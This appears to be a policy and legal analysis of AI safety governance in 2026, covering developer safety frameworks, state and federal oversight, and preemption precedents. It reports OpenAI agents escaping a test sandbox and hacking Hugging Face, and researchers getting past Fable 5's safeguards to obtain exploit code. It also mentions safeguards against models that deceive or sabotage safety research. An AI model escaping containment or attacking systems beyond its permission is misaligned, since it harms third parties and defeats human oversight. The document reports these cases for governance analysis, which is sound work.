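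Anthropic has moved further from a simple list of thresholds. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, is organised around regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review, and a roadmap for future safety work. Recommendations for the whole industry have a separate chapter. The AI Safety Levels, graded sets of safeguards central to earlier versions, are now covered in notes in an appendix.

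For cyberattack, the difference matters most to someone trying to prove that a developer broke its own policy. OpenAI's framework describes specific capabilities and the duties each one triggers, so an outsider can compare published test results with those duties. A policy that relies more on a written argument about overall risk can account for evidence that a fixed list would miss, but violations are harder to prove. An outside reviewer can partly make up for this if they have access to enough information and are free to disagree publicly.

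A developer's threshold can also depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another company releases a model with High cyber ability and weaker safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit that it is making the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. SB 53 would not prevent this, since a company that lowers its safeguards under a published exception is still following its framework. Anthropic's policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

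### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. In the model's safety report, OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but was activating its safeguards for that level anyway.

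The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had left out some of those safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes them as protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. It had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

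The ambiguity comes from the layout of a table in the framework. One column describes the risk at each threshold, and the next lists the safeguards. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and does not mention autonomy. The words OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", are in the risk column. OpenAI can argue that each safeguard addresses the risk beside it and is unnecessary where that risk is absent. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

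On the framework's text alone, the Midas Project seems to have the better argument. Elsewhere, the framework lists a model's lack of autonomous capability as one of the claims OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are adequate. So OpenAI could have accepted that the requirement applied, then argued in a formal safeguards report that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. If a lack of autonomy removed the requirement, OpenAI would have had little reason to list it as a way to meet the requirement.

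The allegation has weaknesses too. The table requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", so any breach may have been in how OpenAI's own staff used the model, which outsiders know little about, rather than in the public release. OpenAI could also argue that it had treated the model as High only as a precaution, without finding that it had crossed the threshold. That argument fits poorly with OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, which explains that the High classification requires additional safeguards. The safeguards it describes include training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and diverting suspicious traffic to a weaker model, both of which mainly address misuse by customers.

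Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, applying it requires judging whether the model was autonomous, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and on the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. So OpenAI wrote the threshold, interpreted it, chose the proxy tests and judged the results. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

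### Who has the last word

OpenAI's leadership makes the company's final decisions, but its interpretation of the framework does not bind a court. California's attorney general can interpret the framework differently and sue, and a judge would then decide what it required. The Midas Project could publicise the alleged breach and complain to the state, but it could not seek SB 53's penalties itself, so OpenAI's interpretation stands if the attorney general does not act.

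It is hard to predict how a judge would read an ambiguous framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a similar approach here would favour the Midas Project. But a framework is not an ordinary contract, and judges may hesitate to impose a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking an unclear rule. SB 53's good-faith exception probably would not settle the matter, because it covers a developer's statements about its compliance. OpenAI's honest belief in its own reading might excuse its statement to Nolan that it was confident in its compliance, but not a failure to follow the framework.

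The timing of OpenAI's explanation might also count against the company. OpenAI explained what it meant by the rule in the safety report released with the model, but the Midas Project argued that it should have clarified the rule before release. If clarifying a rule on release day were enough, a developer could wait to decide what the rule meant until it knew which reading suited its model.

No court has had to answer these questions. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed, and the state does not appear to have announced any enforcement case under SB 53 as of early December 2026.

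### California's lawsuit uses older laws

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a different matter. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days. OpenAI had also told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

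According to news reports, the lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, neither of which is specific to AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. That fits the Act's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

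The older laws have lower penalties but may reach further. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so it would need to prove 400 violations against a defendant to match SB 53's maximum penalty for one. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's public safety promises were deceptive. If that claim succeeds, a developer's safety promises could have legal force even where SB 53 does not apply.

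The nuisance claim could change who judges acceptable risk. The state argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. A court that agreed would be making the judgment that SB 53 leaves to the developer. Its order might set a standard for OpenAI's test environments that OpenAI did not write and could not revise. No court has ruled on the allegations yet. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

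### Whether developers should write their own thresholds

One argument for company-written thresholds is the companies' expertise. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. If legislators had written a score on that test into a statute, the threshold could not now distinguish Astra from a much more capable hacker, and it would be based on flaws that the model might have seen in training. OpenAI's staff noticed the problem and built a replacement within weeks of the newest flaws becoming public. A regulator could hire people with similar skills, but it would still need access to unreleased models and to the details of how the company trained them.

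Companies can also revise their rules much faster than legislatures can. The web page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four versions that took effect between February 24 and May 26, 2026, and another followed on July 8. New York took about nine months to turn the bill its legislature passed in June 2025 into the final text.

The obvious objection is that a company can use the same speed to loosen a rule that has become expensive. OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped persuasion from its framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the risks it tracks most closely to a category for further research. It gave reasons for the second change, including that much of the relevant information is classified and that fissile material is hard to get. They are plausible reasons, but OpenAI alone decided that they were good enough, and SB 53 specifically lists those weapons among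 the sources of catastrophic risk. (The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* does have a tier for them.)

Revisions can tighten the rules too. Google's April version raised one of its security standards. In August, after the Hugging Face attack and the first warnings about Astra, OpenAI announced new safety practices and said it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Readers therefore have to compare the versions, rather than count the revisions, to tell whether a company's standards are getting weaker.

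Supporters of the state laws can reply that the disclosure duties make this comparison possible. That worked to some extent in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where the Midas Project found the alleged breach by comparing two public documents. But California allows developers 30 days to publish a change, so a developer could apparently weaken a rule and release a model before anyone outside knew. Publication also doesn't stop a company that is willing to accept criticism. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically asks a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

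Enforcing promises that companies write themselves can also discourage precision, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one and easier for an attorney general to prove broken. OpenAI exposed itself to the Midas Project's complaint by listing specific safeguards for a particular threshold. The group would have found it much harder to challenge a framework that promised only "appropriate safeguards". SB 53 requires frameworks to cover certain topics, but its penalties still give developers a reason to be less specific about them.

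Outside assessors could reduce this problem, because they can examine what a company does as well as what it has promised. Anthropic's policy provides for external review of its risk reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot the company began in November, which gives four outside research groups a secure place to work on site, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Except for the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, these checks are voluntary, and a developer can later remove them from its framework.

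## Federal testing by voluntary agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department body, provides another voluntary outside check on frontier models by testing them under agreements with their developers. It cannot compel a company to submit a model, and it cannot stop a release. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export control authority to force two models off the market three days after their launch, so developers take a risk if they treat federal views as mere advice.

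### CAISI's powers and agreements

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate companies. CAISI began under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

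CAISI's role comes from the voluntary agreements and from the commerce secretary, who made it the industry's main government contact for testing. A draft House bill from June would have established CAISI in statute and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. CAISI currently receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

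Five developers have signed testing agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated their terms to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, since testing a model that refuses to help with an attack shows little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal.

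The tests focus on threats to national security, including cyberattacks, attacks on critical infrastructure, and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that roughly 30 frontier models answered about half the questions correctly, with the best reaching about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

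### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI did not need an agreement to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, because anyone can download and run it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on May 1, compares it with the most capable public American and Chinese models on benchmarks in five domains. CAISI combined the results into one scale, on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. If a model has a 25% chance of solving a task (odds of one to three), a model 200 points higher would have a 50% chance (even odds), and one 400 points higher would have a 75% chance (three to one). On this scale, DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the frontier.

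One of the cyber tests had 285 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to find hidden text. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that DeepSeek scored 32%, which CAISI estimated from a subset of the challenges, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46%.

Some programmers on the forum Hacker News called the evaluation a "hit piece" and objected to CAISI's use of private benchmarks. This objection is reasonable because outsiders cannot check the results. But keeping the questions private also stops developers from training their models on the answers, the problem that led OpenAI to replace ExploitBench when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

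CAISI's evaluation measured the capability of DeepSeek's model. It did not set a safety threshold or try to determine whether the model was safe. A model eight months behind the frontier may still be dangerous if frontier models are dangerous enough.

Evaluations like this one have become harder to find. By August, Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems, according to the Associated Press. CAISI still publishes guidance on methods, such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November draft on measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do. CAISI has lacked a permanent director since its last one resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this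 could lead CAISI to soften its findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

### From proposed clearance to a voluntary order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed federal officials. By early May, the administration was considering whether to require government clearance before the release of certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the idea to the FDA's review of new drugs, the National Law Review reports. The CAISI agreements, by contrast, allow a developer to release a model whatever CAISI finds.

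President Donald Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. He was worried about losing ground to China, according to Associated Press reporting cited in THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that he had reportedly received calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and from technology executives. She describes the May version as broader than the final one, but that does not establish that it required clearance. A clearance rule would probably also have faced a legal obstacle, because no statute gives an agency a general power to license AI models like the power Congress gave the FDA to keep drugs off the market.

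Trump signed the final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. Its review process covers only cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, assesses models with a classified benchmarking process. It designs that process with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence. NIST, CAISI's parent, is only consulted through the Commerce Department. After the assessment, the NSA's director consults other officials and decides which models are "covered frontier models".

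A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on October 1 and to the public on October 20, government testing could begin on September 1, seven weeks before the public release.

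The NSA's capability threshold is secret. A developer can calculate whether a model has passed 10^26 operations, but only the government can tell the developer whether the order covers the model. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU AI Act's public criteria for classifying risk.

The order does not specify what follows an adverse finding. It does not require the developer to fix the problem, delay the release or tell the public. It also bars reading the review provisions as authority for mandatory licensing, and it gives developers no right to sue the government over how a review is conducted. But it leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, so an official who learned something alarming in a voluntary test could still use a compulsory power if one applied.

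The detailed framework may cover adverse findings more fully, but the White House has kept it secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials reviewed a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on August 4. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The administration finalised the framework that month but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

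### The models that federal officials held back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

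The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small, because many weaker models could find the same flaws and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has a strong interest in the outcome, but its claim is specific enough for others to test.

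Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Fable had been unavailable for nearly three weeks.

Testing before release did not prevent the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Anthropic Response to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspension* (2026), a blog's paraphrase of the company's June 12 statement, lists the US government among the bodies that had helped test them.

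The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although it had concluded in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. The controls ended after 18 days, apparently before any court had ruled on whether they were lawful.

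The government also influenced a release without issuing an order. On June 26, another developer, apparently OpenAI with GPT-5.6, announced that it was limiting a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The general release followed on July 9. The developer could have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose its newest products overnight. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the action against Anthropic "a de facto licensing regime". That seems right for those few weeks, although under a real licensing system developers would have known in advance what they had to show.

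In the autumn the administration returned to voluntary promises. On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a one-page accord at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, a team to check them, and outside audits. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) compares the accord to pledges Biden obtained in 2023 and calls the federal testing body "a bit player" in the current debate. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in early December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The companies choose the auditors, and the accord gives CAISI no power to block releases.

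### How a voluntary test becomes the practical standard

The export controls probably gave developers a stronger reason to agree to voluntary testing than anything in the June 2 order did. Developers now know that if a model surprises officials, they may restrict it within days of its release. Giving officials early access makes a surprise less likely, though Anthropic found that it does not rule one out. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, along with staff and computing power to support the testing.

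Procurement can have a similar effect. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement, according to NIST's website. If an agency made a CAISI test a condition of a contract, a developer could still refuse, but it would lose the sale. Private customers may then ask for the same evidence. The National Law Review reports that NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk already serves as a baseline in contracts and supplier checks.

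Developers also have a reason to take part besides pressure. The NSA may know which software flaws foreign governments are exploiting, or how skilled their hackers already are. A company can't learn this from its own tests, and without it may misjudge how much its model would help an attacker. The June 2 order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer that doesn't take part may never learn that its model has crossed the federal threshold.

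A good result helps a company's reputation too. Anthropic cited CAISI's view of its safeguards when it announced Fable's return. But customers will give CAISI's approval less weight if they suspect the White House influenced it.

Public promises can also make a voluntary test legally binding. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might penalise companies that break the commitments they made at the White House. California's SB 53 would do this more directly, by holding a large developer to any promise of CAISI testing in its published framework. All three state laws also allow the state to designate a federal document as a way of complying. A state might designate the ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing described in ExecutiveGov's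 *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, if it found them at least as strict as its own reporting rules.

### A passed test is not a legal defence

Suppose CAISI tests a model in February 2027 and finds its cyber safeguards excellent. The developer then releases the model without the risk report that California requires, and later misses New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. Both states could still seek penalties, because a good test result doesn't fulfill the developer's duties under state law to publish and report certain information.

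Preemption would not help the developer either. A CAISI agreement is not an act of Congress or a regulation, and the June 2 order does not purport to displace state law. Even FDA approval did not protect the manufacturer in *Wyeth v. Levine*, and a favourable result from a voluntary test is a much weaker basis for a defence.

The result could still be useful as evidence. In a case like California's nuisance suit against OpenAI, a developer might cite a CAISI test to show that it had taken reasonable care, while the state could cite a bad result to show that the developer knew of the danger. Either side might struggle to obtain or use a confidential result.

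Classified results may be an exception. If federal law forbade a developer to disclose a finding, a state probably could not punish the developer for omitting it from a report, but the developer would still have to report what it had learned from its own tests. Apart from that exception, a federal test replaces a state duty only where state law allows it. California, New York and Illinois have enacted clauses that do, but passing a single test would not satisfy them.

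### Whether classified information makes evaluation a federal job

Bullock argues that only the federal government can realistically be trusted with very complex, high-stakes national security projects, and that it has far more regulatory capacity than any state. A large part of the case for federal evaluation is that the work requires classified information. To judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to know which steps are hard and which answers are correct, and much of that is secret. A state agency writing its own test would face the same obstacle that OpenAI cited when it began tracking nuclear weapons less closely, and publishing the answers would be dangerous.

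The argument seems correct for that kind of test. It is weaker for cyberattack and chemistry tests, many of which are useful without access to secrets. Scale AI's experts helped write DualChem, and researchers at Amazon found the weakness in Fable's safeguards. States can also use outside experts, as Illinois plans to do for its audits. Bullock replies that Illinois lacks the capacity to supervise a complex audit programme, and that auditors paid by developers will compete to be lenient. That is a serious criticism of the Illinois law, but it concerns money and staff, which a state could provide, rather than access to secrets.

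The states can also make a more basic reply, that classified information can help show what a model can do but cannot settle how much risk the public should accept, or whether a company should have to publish its safety plan and report its accidents. California can enforce those duties without access to classified information. A federal agency could run the classified tests while states continued to enforce their own laws, and cleared officials could tell a state their conclusion without revealing how they reached it.

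CAISI's recent history strengthens the states' case. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that state lawmakers have been "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress has stalled. CAISI has no permanent director, has a budget of $10 million and has stopped publishing its evaluations, so it is a poor substitute for that backstop, even with its access to secret information. More money and a statute could fix much of this, but Congress would still have to decide separately whether to stop states from imposing their own duties.

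## Earlier conflicts over radiation limits and car emissions

Congress has faced this choice before with other dangerous technologies. The courts struck down one state's lower limit on radiation from nuclear reactors because they concluded that Congress had given the federal government sole control. For car pollution, Congress set a national standard but let California apply for permission to set a stricter one, which other states may copy. Congress has since changed both arrangements, giving states more power over radioactive air pollution in 1977 and revoking three of California's permissions in 2025.

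### Minnesota's limit for the Monticello reactor

In the late 1960s the Northern States Power Company was building a reactor at Monticello, Minnesota, about 40 miles north of Minneapolis and St. Paul. A reactor of this type releases some radioactive gas through a tall stack, mainly because a few fuel rods develop tiny leaks. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then licensed reactors, limited these releases, but the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency set a much lower limit in a 1969 permit.

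Both governments measured the releases in curies per second, where a curie is the amount of radioactive material in which 37 billion atoms decay each second. The federal licence eventually allowed 0.27 curies per second from the stack. Minnesota's draft permit, which the state sent to the Atomic Energy Commission (1969) for comment, allowed an annual average of 0.01, or about 4% of the federal figure. A law review note from the time, *Jurisdiction–Atomic Energy–Federal Pre-emption and State Regulation of Radioactive Air Pollution*, gives the state's final limit as about 2% of the federal level. That percentage fits a comparison with the 0.48 curies per second that the company originally proposed, which the Atomic Energy Commission (1970) was still reviewing at the start of 1970.

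Minnesota's adviser, Ernest Tsivoglou, told the state agency that the international radiation limits behind the federal rules would give adequate protection by themselves. But he thought a plant should keep its releases as far below those limits as it practically could, though zero releases were neither practical nor necessary. So the two governments agreed on how to measure radiation and largely agreed on how harmful it was, but they disagreed about what level of release was acceptable.

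The company expected typical releases of about 0.01 curies per second, almost exactly what Minnesota would allow. It had reason to object, because this left no margin for bad fuel. Morris (1971), the AEC's director of reactor licensing, reported that the plant released a tiny fraction of its federal allowance in its first six months. The fuel then deteriorated, and by November 1971 releases had risen to roughly 0.011 curies per second, about 4% of the federal limit. A year of releases at that rate would have exceeded the limit in Minnesota's draft.

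Northern States Power sued Minnesota in August 1969. *Northern States Power Co. v. Minnesota* (Devitt, 1970) records that both sides accepted that the plant could not start up without breaking some of the permit's conditions. Trying to comply would have required substantial alterations and some specially made equipment, and the state was threatening criminal penalties. Both sides also agreed not to argue about whether the federal or state limits were adequate, so Judge Devitt had to decide only who had the power to set them.

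### Why the courts gave the AEC sole control

Devitt ruled for the company in December 1970. The federal appeals court for the region upheld his decision two to one in 1971, and the Supreme Court affirmed it without an opinion in 1972.

In *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota*, Chief Judge Matthes (1971) found implied field preemption. The Atomic Energy Act had no clause barring state radiation limits, and nobody claimed that obeying both governments was physically impossible. Matthes relied mainly on Congress's 1959 amendments, which allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to hand control of some less dangerous radioactive materials to any state that signed an agreement, but required it to keep control of reactors. He reasoned that Congress would not have needed these agreements if states could already regulate radiation on their own.

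The amendments also had a savings clause, which preserved state power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". Matthes inferred that states had no power to regulate for protection against those hazards. The committee that wrote the bill had said more directly in its report that a given material should be regulated by either the AEC or a state, "but not by both".

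Matthes also thought a single regulator should weigh safety against industrial progress. Congress had told the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to control its dangers, and he worried that overprotective states might hold the industry back. His argument resembles the later one in *Geier*, where a state-law duty to install airbags would have upset a balance that a federal department had deliberately struck.

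Judge Van Oosterhout dissented, pointing out that Congress had known about Minnesota's plans to license reactors when it passed the 1959 amendments. The committee's lawyer had asked whether the bill should expressly preempt state rules, and a lawyer for the AEC had replied that it might be better to leave such details to the courts. Van Oosterhout also objected that no court had heard evidence on whether Minnesota's limits were reasonable, even though the majority feared that state limits might be excessive.

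His criticism of the drafting is fair, since Congress could have avoided nearly three years of litigation with one clear sentence. But the majority's reading of the text seems better, because the savings clause's exception for radiation would otherwise have had little purpose. An AI statute could produce the same result. If Congress required a federal licence for every frontier model and added that states could still regulate those models "for purposes other than catastrophic risk", a court might well conclude that states had lost their power over catastrophic risk, even without an express preemption clause.

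In 1972 another appeals court relied on the decision to strike down an Illinois law on radiation from nuclear plants, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1972).

Minnesota's limit still influenced the Monticello plant. During the litigation, the company and the state agreed to pursue extra equipment to reduce the plant's gas releases. In April 1971, a few months after a court ruled that the company did not have to meet the state's limit, the company asked the AEC to approve a design. The new system would hold the gas for at least 50 hours instead of 30 minutes, so much more of its radioactivity would decay before release. The designers expected average releases of about 0.012 curies per second, close to the state's limit.

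### What states regained and what they had kept

In 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to include radioactive substances in its definition of an air pollutant. The Act generally lets states set stricter limits than the federal ones for fixed sources such as power plants, so a state could now restrict the gas from a reactor's stack as Minnesota had tried to do in 1969. The change did not cover radioactive liquids, which Minnesota's permit had also limited.

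Congress kept a federal check on this new state power. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's licensing work, finds that a state limit would endanger public health or safety at a reactor, the limit does not apply to that reactor unless the president decides otherwise within 90 days. A similar check might suit some AI rules. If a state required developers to publish detailed results from tests of their models' bioweapons capabilities, a federal body with access to classified information could block publication that would help an attacker, while leaving the state's reporting deadlines and audits in force.

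States had also kept the power to regulate reactors for reasons other than radiation. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a California law that halted new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. California defended the law on economic grounds, arguing that without a disposal method, spent fuel would accumulate and plants might have to shut down early, leaving customers to pay for them. The Court upheld the law because states had traditionally decided whether they needed new power plants and what electricity should cost.

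The Court added that a ban based on safety would have intruded on the federal field. It accepted California's stated purpose and declined to investigate individual legislators' motives. The same halt in construction could therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on the state's stated reason. If Congress took exclusive control of frontier AI safety, a state could probably still refuse a new data centre because of its effect on electricity bills, but a refusal based on the danger of the models inside would be much harder to defend.

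Damages suits also survived. Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel. In November 1974 tests found plutonium on her body and in her apartment, and she died in a car crash days later. Her father sued the company under Oklahoma law, and a jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Kerr-McGee argued that a state could not use punitive damages to regulate nuclear safety when it had no power to do so directly.

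The Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984). It acknowledged the tension between exclusive federal control of safety and large awards under state law, but concluded that Congress had been willing to tolerate it. Congress had assumed that victims would sue under state law when it passed a 1957 law to limit and insure the industry's liability for nuclear accidents.

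For AI, *Silkwood* is more useful to someone seeking damages than to a state seeking to change how a developer works. A company that has to pay damages can still choose whether to change its practices, but it loses that choice under a court order. California's nuisance suit against OpenAI asks a judge to order changes, so it is closer to Minnesota's permit in this respect. Congress also has no history of assuming that victims of AI accidents will rely on state law, so a court would have less evidence of what Congress intended.

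### California's exception for car pollution

In 1957, California began a statewide effort to control pollution from cars, about a decade before the federal government did. By 1967 carmakers faced the prospect of many different state standards, so Congress barred every state except California from setting its own standards for new vehicles. In *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a September 2026 decision, Judge Howell recounts that Congress saw California as a kind of laboratory whose experiments would benefit the whole country. The first federal emission standards drew heavily on California's.

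California must ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver, which lifts federal preemption for a particular set of standards. The state first determines that its standards, "in the aggregate", will protect public health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA can refuse a waiver only if it finds that this determination is arbitrary and capricious, that California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards are inconsistent with the section of the Act governing federal vehicle standards. That section requires, among other things, that manufacturers have enough time to develop the technology. According to Howell, the EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and fully refused only one.

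Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards without their own waiver, but they must copy the standards exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of the standards. California's air regulator estimated that the states following its standards accounted for 39.7% of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles.

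Manufacturers therefore face at most two sets of standards and can build either "federal cars" or "California cars", as Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* explains. New York may choose either set but cannot create its own. When a car is sold in California under a waiver, the Act treats meeting the state standards as meeting the federal ones, so California's standards are the operative ones there.

### A worked example of the aggregate test

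Before 1977, California's standards had to be stricter than the federal ones. The state wanted tighter limits on nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, but cutting those emissions made it harder to cut carbon monoxide with the engines of the time. Congress added the words "in the aggregate" so that California could accept a looser limit on one pollutant in exchange for a tighter limit on another.

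Suppose there are only two pollutants, with these illustrative limits in grams per mile.

| Pollutant | Federal limit | California limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Carbon monoxide | 4 | 5 |

California's limit is stricter than the federal one for nitrogen oxides (0.2 grams per mile rather than 0.4) but looser for carbon monoxide (5 rather than 4). Deciding which set of limits is more protective requires an estimate of how much harm a gram of each pollutant does. If a gram of nitrogen oxides does as much harm as 20 grams of carbon monoxide, a car at the federal limits does 12 units of harm per mile (0.4 × 20 + 4) and a car at California's limits does 9 (0.2 × 20 + 5), so California's limits are more protective.

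If a gram of nitrogen oxides does only four times as much harm, the federal total is 5.6 units and California's is 5.8, so California's package is slightly less protective. The two packages are equally protective at a ratio of five to one. These comparisons all use the same emission limits and change only the estimate of relative harm.

California makes that estimate, which the Clean Air Act does not supply, and much of the state's power comes from making it first. The EPA cannot reject the estimate merely because its own scientists would have chosen a different ratio. If credible studies put the ratio anywhere between 3 and 20, California could reasonably choose 10, and the EPA would struggle to show that the choice was arbitrary.

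### How Congress revoked three waivers

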